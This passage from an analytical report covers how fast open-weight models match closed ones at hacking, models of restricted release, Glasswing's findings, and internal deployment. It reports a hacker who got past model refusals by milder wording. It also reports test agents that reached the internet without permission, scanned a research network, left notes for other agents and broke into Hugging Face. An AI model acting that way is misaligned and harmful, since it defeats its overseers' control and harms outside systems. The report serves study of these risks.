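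The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so one attempt with Opus 4.5 cost as much as about 45 with V4-Pro. AISI compared the models at equal numbers of tokens, so the lag may be shorter for an attacker with a fixed budget.

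In American tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6 at hacking and on par in overall ability with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was still "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, according to CAISI's full report.

### Catching up with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

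It was premature to argue in June, as Uren (2026) did in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had only reached the level of models released before Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3, released in July, did badly at building exploits. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of its choice, while the most capable models did so with 20 of the flaws on average. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming, which would explain why its general scores were so much better than its exploit results.

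Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after the company announced that model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold "by all measures", but it scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, below Mythos Preview at 165 and GPT-5.5 at 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 can probably do the kind of work that made Mythos Preview alarming, though less reliably.

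Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and as downloadable weights on 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The lag between Mythos 5 and the public weights was just under five months, so AISI concluded that its July estimate had broadly held even though the models had become far more capable.

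### Why the estimates differ

Tests of general ability usually show a shorter lag than tests of hacking. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its estimate seven months earlier was three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score.

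| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Several, on average | 4 months |
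| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Some of the differences arise because researchers measure the lag to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Raschka counted 93 days as of 3 December, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI also counted its October figure back from the date of the comparison. Its hacking scores place GLM-5.3 between GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. Z.ai had planned to publish the weights in late August, and counting back from then gives a lag of about four to six months, close to AISI's range. The lag at release shows how long it took for an ability to appear in an open-weight model, while the later figure shows how far behind the best open-weight model is on the date of the comparison.

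The choice of tests matters at least as much. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the leading closed models in July 2024, a count that starts on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored the same models on different benchmarks and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December. The lag behind GPT-4o was therefore ten weeks or seven months, depending on the test.

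Combined scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, a score of 151.6 with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 scored 158, near the top of that range. A difference of a few points can change the estimated lag by months, since a company may take that long to release its next model.

Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, or on similar ones, even by accident. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. This suggests that public scores understate the lag. But the private tests may also cover skills at which open-weight models are weaker, which would widen the gap even if no one had trained on the public questions.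 For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly, almost twice the lag on its general index.

Epoch AI found that older security benchmarks, on which many models scored near the top, barely showed Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. A good score on CyberGym doesn't show whether a model can turn those flaws into attacks.

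All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a developer releases or announces a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. He also excludes models that only selected customers can use, although those are the models whose restrictions are in question. If a company finishes a model in January, gives it to partners in April and sells it to everyone in June, and an open-weight model matches it in September, the lag is eight, five or three months, depending on the starting date.

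A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller difference in ability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, according to AISI. If the length doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that the leading model can do tasks

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as long. At the older rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months corresponds to tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. At the newer rate, 4 to 7 months corresponds to 1.8 to 2.8 times. Open-weight models may therefore have got closer in time without getting closer in what they can do. This is a rough comparison, because the newer estimate also covers part of the period in which AISI measured the longer lag.

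### Small models and Mythos Preview's findings

AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding security flaws, argued in April 2026 that cheap substitutes for much of Mythos Preview's work already existed. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to small, inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. Each model answered once, without tools.

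All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on how very large numbers wrap around in the computer's arithmetic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B called the code robust. AISLE also showed more than 25 models a harmless piece of code that looked dangerous, and some small models judged it correctly when much larger ones didn't. Fort concludes that hacking ability is "jagged", meaning no single model is best at every part of the job.

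The test's obvious weakness is that the models didn't have to search for the faulty function. AISLE had already found it for them and, in the FreeBSD case, also told them that one of the function's values came from the network. Fort acknowledges this and replies that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search. He has a point, since Anthropic's engineers also pointed each copy of Mythos Preview at a single file. But a file can contain many functions, and nobody told Mythos Preview which one was faulty.

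Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

As with the classifiers on hosted models, there are many false alarms when almost everything checked is harmless. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, the two-thirds false-alarm rate from AISLE's test would wrongly flag about 6,700 functions, and a rate of 1% would wrongly flag 100. The rate on ordinary code should be lower, because the test used repaired functions, which still look a lot like faulty ones.

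Fort answers that the software and people around the model have to remove the false alarms, and that they provide most of the value. AISLE's record supports this. Outsiders have confirmed over 180 flaws that its system found in more than 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic. This is good evidence that a skilled team could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but weaker evidence about small open-weight models, since AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's. In June, AISLE claimed that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

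### From a flaw to a working attack

AISLE also gave the small models some details about the system's defences and asked how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview had got around this limit by splitting its attack over 15 requests. The small models reasoned sensibly about the attack, but none of them thought of splitting it this way. A few suggested other ways around the limit, which AISLE didn't test. Fort accepts that this inventive step set Mythos Preview apart, though he expects that small models would do better with tools and more time.

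By October an open-weight model could build working exploits for Firefox, a widely used browser. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. If someone using one of those versions visited a website containing the exploit, the attacker could take files from their computer.

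The fixes showed GLM-5.3 where to look, so the experiment tested its ability to build an exploit much more than its ability to find a vulnerability. Lambert points out that an attacker would also have to set up the website and get people to visit it. Even so, Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February, had produced only two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts.

How long other models take to gain the same ability depends on the task. When Anthropic announced the flaws Mythos Preview had found, small models could already recognise some of them if someone picked out the relevant code. Open-weight models took about five more months to become good at building exploits, and about seven to match a later Mythos model in simulated network attacks.

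### The hardware needed to run a substitute

An open-weight model is a substitute only for people who can run it. The weights alone take up

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8,

and the computer needs more memory for the text it is working on.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |
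| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,340 GB | 340 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). A good graphics card for a home computer has about 32 GB of memory, so it could not hold any of these models. Kimi K3 would need at least 18 data-centre processors with 80 GB each just to store its compressed weights. Moonshot recommends 64, presumably to allow for long prompts and a reasonable speed.

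Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the computer still has to keep the whole model readily available, because the next token may need different parameters.

Most users can rent processors or pay a company to run the model instead of owning the hardware. This can be cheap. AISI estimated the cost of a long attack with GLM-5.2 at $46. But a company that runs the model can see the requests and add its own safeguards. To avoid this, an attacker has to rent or buy enough processors and know how to set them up, which is feasible for an organised criminal group but difficult for a teenager.

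People with only a home computer have to wait for smaller models to improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. If this also holds for hacking, a model comparable to Mythos Preview could run on a home computer by spring 2027. The finding predates Mythos Preview and concerns general performance, so hacking ability may take longer.

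### What could change the lag

A shortage of computing power could lengthen the lag. Most leading open-weight models come from China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also found that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. If most of it keeps going to American companies, *R* in the earlier formula will grow, and each new ability will take longer to match. However, Chinese labs were already short of chips in 2025 and early 2026, when AISI found that the lag in hacking was getting shorter.

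Closed developers may also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts. A developer gets no such feedback from copies that run on other people's computers, although Moonshot and Z.ai also host their own models and could collect some there.

Cheaper methods of improving an existing model could shorten the lag. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training comes after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pre-training is often the most expensive stage. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Moonshot also made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence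 Index, a newer combined score than the one Raschka used, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

The lag also depends on whether developers that catch up publish their weights. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and published the weights afterwards. If the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, the public would have to rely on weaker models even if both companies kept pace. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Two days later, Ergo was the best American open-weight model but was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

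## What does delay achieve, and for whom?

Open-weight models took about five months to gain abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that withholds a model can therefore expect to delay wider access to similar abilities by months. The delay helps if the people kept waiting are mostly attackers, or if defenders get useful work done before it ends.

### Who waits longer

Commey models this mathematically. Under a restriction, two groups look for a substitute: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and ordinary defenders, such as volunteer programmers and small security teams. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a reseller or wait for a rival's release. Adversaries find one at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. A rate of 2 means an average wait of six months.

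Access counts for more the sooner it comes, so Commey discounts the future at a yearly rate ρ. A group with rate λ can then expect a discounted access time of

*E* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A group that waits *T* years and then has access forever gets discounted access of e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ. Averaging this over all possible waits gives the formula. Since *E* rises with λ, a restriction gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D.

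In Commey's illustrative example, adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, and the annual discount rate, ρ, is 0.35. Adversaries then wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years of access. The restriction cuts this to an average of 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose more. Defenders would still get a substitute first in about 42% of cases.

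This isn't yet an argument for release, because Commey's third group, opportunistic attackers, has almost no other way to get the ability. If *q* is how useful the model is to a group, releasing it adds an expected *q*e^(−λ*t*) to what that group can do after *t* years. With *q* set to 1 and the same rates, after one year release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers. A restriction can therefore put defenders at a disadvantage against sophisticated adversaries and still be worth having because it stops opportunistic attackers.

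Some amateurs don't need the best model, though. Uren describes a hacker with little apparent skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so withholding Mythos Preview would not have delayed this person. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every objection by using milder wording.

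### The odds of a head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and to the public later. If those defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the private window lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the time window ends.

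In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4) and the window lasts one year (τ = 1). The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989. Their product, the chance of a head start, is about 0.11, and it is much higher when defenders are faster.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Three-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
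|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ_S = 4) | 7% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 3 months (λ_S = 4) | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 month (μ = 12) | 3 months (λ_S = 4) | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 42% | 70% | 72% |

When adversaries can get a substitute quickly, a longer delay adds almost nothing, and a developer that wants to help defenders should focus on helping them deploy sooner. A very short delay fails because defenders often can't finish deploying before it ends. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Even if no adversary could have got a substitute elsewhere, defenders who take five months on average would have had only a 9% chance of finishing in that time, and defenders who take one month on average would have had a 37% chance.

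Commey's formulas assume that each group searches independently, with a chance of success that stays the same from day to day. But when a model's weights are released openly, everyone can download them on the same date. If a substitute arrives for everyone after *t* years, the chance that defenders have finished by then is 1 − e^(−μ*t*). With a lag of five months, that is 19% for the two-year defenders, 65% for the five-month defenders and 99% for the one-month defenders. The ranking is the same as in the table, but the fast defenders are much safer than in the table because no adversary can find a substitute early by chance.

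### What Commey proves and what he assumes

The results on access time and head starts follow from the assumptions by a few lines of algebra. Commey also proves a result about when releasing the weights does less harm overall than keeping control. Let θ be the net loss from release if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a share of the harm they would do with immediate access. If θ lies between 0 and 1, release becomes the better policy once λ_S exceeds

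ρθ/(1 − θ).

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if adversaries' average wait is under about 2.9 years. With θ at 0.9, release is better only if their average wait is under about four months. If amateurs would do enough damage to push θ above 1, release is worse however quickly the sophisticated adversaries catch up.

Commey's overall rankings of release policies rest on numbers he chose for illustration. At his baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against reading that length as a recommendation. He then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Those percentages reflect the ranges he chose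 and are weak evidence of how the policies would perform in practice. Controlled access came out best 7.7% of the time when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them.

Nobody has measured λ_S, λ_D or μ. The lag between closed and open-weight models is related to λ_S, but a spy who steals weights doesn't have to wait for an open release, and a gang that downloads a model may need months to make use of it. There is better evidence on how quickly defenders turn access into protection.

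### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the project found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and scanning open-source software up to October found another 5,500. Anthropic rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. It based the total on a survey of some of the partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times as large.

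Far fewer repairs are visible from outside. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and wrote that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check reports and to design and deploy patches. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had passed 1,596 findings to maintainers by 22 May, and they had patched 97. If maintainers had had the average report for a month, μ would be about 0.75 a year, much closer to that of the slowest defenders in the table than to that of the fastest.

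The gap between findings and fixes then widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. It had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 over the same period. VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the project from early on, takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait in the queue; if so, attackers can find them too.

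Some of the findings were also of little value. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all low-severity. After the May report, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

These figures cover only part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger includes only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly repairs. The ledger also lags. VulnCheck lists 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the fixes in the ledger.

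Firefox shows how quickly a defender with paid staff can fix bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and improved methods for steering them and filtering out bad reports. A volunteer who maintains a small library in their spare time can't fix fourteen times as many bugs just because they receive more reports.

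AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that one run of an OpenAI system produced 948 working exploits that gave full control of Linux machines, along with a patch for each flaw. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. But somebody still has to check each patch and install it on the machines that need it, and AI-written patches sometimes add new flaws.

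VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and considers this evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may be right, but a successful head start would also produce a low number, because defenders would have repaired the flaws before attackers knew of them. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many attackers would have found the same flaws without Glasswing.

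### A fix shows attackers where to look

A software patch protects only the people who install it. Releasing it puts everyone else in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave users time to update.

Anthropic tested how much of that time remains. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and these gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. The first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and the slowest complete exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The Decoder quotes Anthropic's conclusion that one person could turn a month of patches into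 exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars.

In June, that result came from a restricted model. Epoch AI's October experiment with Firefox fixes used GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. It also started earlier in the process, because Firefox is open source and its developers' code changes become public before the finished update reaches users. A careful user could have installed the patch in Anthropic's Windows and Firefox tests, but no patch is available yet during the gap that Epoch AI studied. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but that doesn't help much if a model can work out the flaw from the changed code.

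The head-start formula also describes this second race. Suppose a user takes a week on average to install an update, and an attacker takes a day on average to build and launch an exploit. The user installs the update before the attack in one case out of eight. If automatic updates cut the user's average to a day, that rises to half. These times are invented, but real attackers are already about this fast. According to Digital Today, Google's M-Trends 2026 report records attacks on two software tools 20 hours and less than 10 hours after the flaws became public.

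Disclosure rules are changing in response. Anthropic's May update explains that, by convention, people who find a flaw publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, will publish after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and will cut the period to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, but they are hard on maintainers who have already asked for fewer reports.

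### A cryptographic discovery withheld

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a discovery rather than a product. They announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, working independently and testing models it had not released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so no software update can correct them. The remedy is to replace the affected systems with newer "post-quantum" ones, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

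OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including models they use internally, to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has said which standards the weaknesses affect, or whether the weaknesses break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

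Anthropic had handled another result differently a few days earlier. It had found a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum methods, which it showed to several cryptographers in private and then published. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer, so publishing it did not enable anyone to carry it out. The companies' secrecy about the other weaknesses suggests that they are less sure those would be safe to publish.

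Whether withholding works here depends on whether the systems can be replaced before somebody else finds the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer. An executive order had already brought the US government's deadline for its own agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Two laboratories have made such discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that a third with a similar model could do so too. Publishing the dates of these discoveries would help outsiders estimate how often they happen.

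Announcing that a weakness exists also helps rivals, who learn that a search for it is likely to succeed. The companies had little choice, since nobody will replace a working system for an undisclosed reason. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and could not give details, but told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods that protect most web traffic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes how the mere appearance of a website for a new group of expert reviewers set off rumours of a catastrophe before Anthropic published its post-quantum work.

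Delay also does nothing for messages that somebody has already recorded. The National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A rule of thumb that cryptographers credit to Michele Mosca says that information is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how many years it must stay secret, *y* is how long the replacement takes and *z* is how long adversaries need to get a working attack. Take medical records that must stay private for 20 years, at a hospital that switches in 2030. An adversary who intercepts them just before the switch can expose them with any attack that becomes usable before 2050. Withholding the method raises *z*, but faster replacement is the only thing that lowers *y*.

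Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because other people can make the same mathematical discoveries. Her distinction is also useful for AI models. A developer can keep an attack secret while telling defenders what to replace, which they can do without seeing the attack.

### Using the time to adapt

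If an ability will spread anyway, the time before it does is mainly a chance to prepare. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should focus on using it, because trying to stop the spread for good would fail and would require heavy-handed controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) divides the preparation into measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For an attack on a hospital, criminal penalties might deter the attacker, patched software might keep them out, and offline backups would let the hospital recover if both failed, whichever AI model the attacker used.

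Uren reaches a similar view from a security perspective. He thinks policymakers should prepare for a time when everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desktop computer, and calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He overstates the difficulty of keeping them from people who can't run a large open-weight model or don't know how to use one, but those people will not be in that position forever.

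The main objection to relying on adaptation is that people may not adapt. Large companies can move quickly, but hospitals and water utilities often run old equipment that is hard to update. Commey therefore suggests tying a private window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. A developer could then see whether the delay was achieving anything. The developer would also need a plan for missed targets, because adversaries will keep looking for substitutes even if defenders fall far behind.

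Governments and companies have started to set up programmes for getting flaws fixed. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and prioritises flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for repair times. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started a project to help open-source maintainers, which is a more direct response to the shortage that held up Glasswing's findings than finding more flaws would be.

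### Does waiting make the next jump larger?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, argues that holding models back can leave society less prepared. People learn what AI can do by using it. If developers keep improving their models internally while the public has only older ones, the eventual release brings a bigger change at once, and fewer people have had time to understand the risks or build defences. Wide access also keeps the most powerful tools from belonging only to a few companies and their partners. The essay advises against delaying release unless the developer also slows its development and internal use.

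The size of the jump depends on the kind of delay. If a developer finishes a better model every two months and releases each one three months late, the public still gets a new model every two months, and each step is as large as without the delay. Steps get larger when a developer skips releases. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, two months of progress makes the tasks 1.3 times as long, and six months makes them 2.4 times as long. This objection therefore applies much less to a regular, predictable delay than to an indefinite one that ends suddenly.

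Developers can also tell people about a model they have not released. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results in April, so companies that had never used the model could speed up their updates. A written account is less convincing than a model people can try, as the disputes over Anthropic's claims showed, but it provides some of the same warning without giving attackers the model.

The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, that its effect over one to five years is unclear, and that the biggest drawback of public release may be faster AI research by competitors, who can automate their work with the model or distil it. Its author thinks that Mythos-class models pose little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Much of the argument depends on that judgement. Someone who expects serious damage from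 criminals in the first few months, before the most important software is fixed, has good reason to accept a somewhat larger step later.

### Why biology is different

In software, defenders can use the withheld model to find a flaw, repair it and send the repair to millions of computers before an attack happens. Each month of delay can leave attackers with fewer flaws to use, as long as people install the repairs and new code doesn't add flaws just as fast.

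Human bodies can't be updated the way software can. A vaccine protects against a particular pathogen or family of pathogens, and developers usually need to know which, so a head start helps little against a pathogen that nobody has made yet. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Defenders can prepare in more general ways, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, cleaning indoor air, monitoring sewage and stockpiling masks, but this takes years of construction and regulation, and an AI model can do only a small part of it.

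In Commey's terms, μ is low for biology and the permanent loss from a mistake is high, so a short defender-first window achieves very little. Delay is useful there for a different reason: it can keep dangerous abilities away from people who have no other way to get them. This favours long restrictions on a narrow set of abilities, which filtering makes more practical in biology than in hacking. *Beware delaying public deployment* also suggests that refusing dangerous biology requests harms defenders less than refusing security work. Such refusals still do some harm, since Fable 5 still turns away some drug researchers, but making them wait six months for a better model doesn't leave a hospital's network open to attack.

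## Do release controls cover models used only inside the developer?

A developer that delays a model's release usually keeps using the model internally. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment, making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Release controls mostly don't cover internal deployment, because they limit outsiders' access. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and that such periods commonly last weeks or months.

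Developers spend part of this time testing the model and correcting its faults. They also use it to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a model that does some of their work is valuable to the developer even if no customer ever pays for it.

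Internal models often have fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies accept the risk because the users are employees and refusals would hinder research. Internal models can also have permissions that no customer's model would get, such as reading private code, starting training runs and directing other AI systems. An employee with enough access could cause harm with such a system, deliberately or through careless instructions.

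### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder that Hugging Face found in its systems in July 2026 came from a test of this kind. Hugging Face had investigated it with a Chinese model after commercial ones refused to help. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and reduced the models' refusals. Many copies of the models worked as agents, each on its own problem and without direct internet access.

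Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model carried out most of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents in a shared internal service | Nothing reported |
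| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw instances of this |
| 27 June | Some scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | Their heavy use brought down the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
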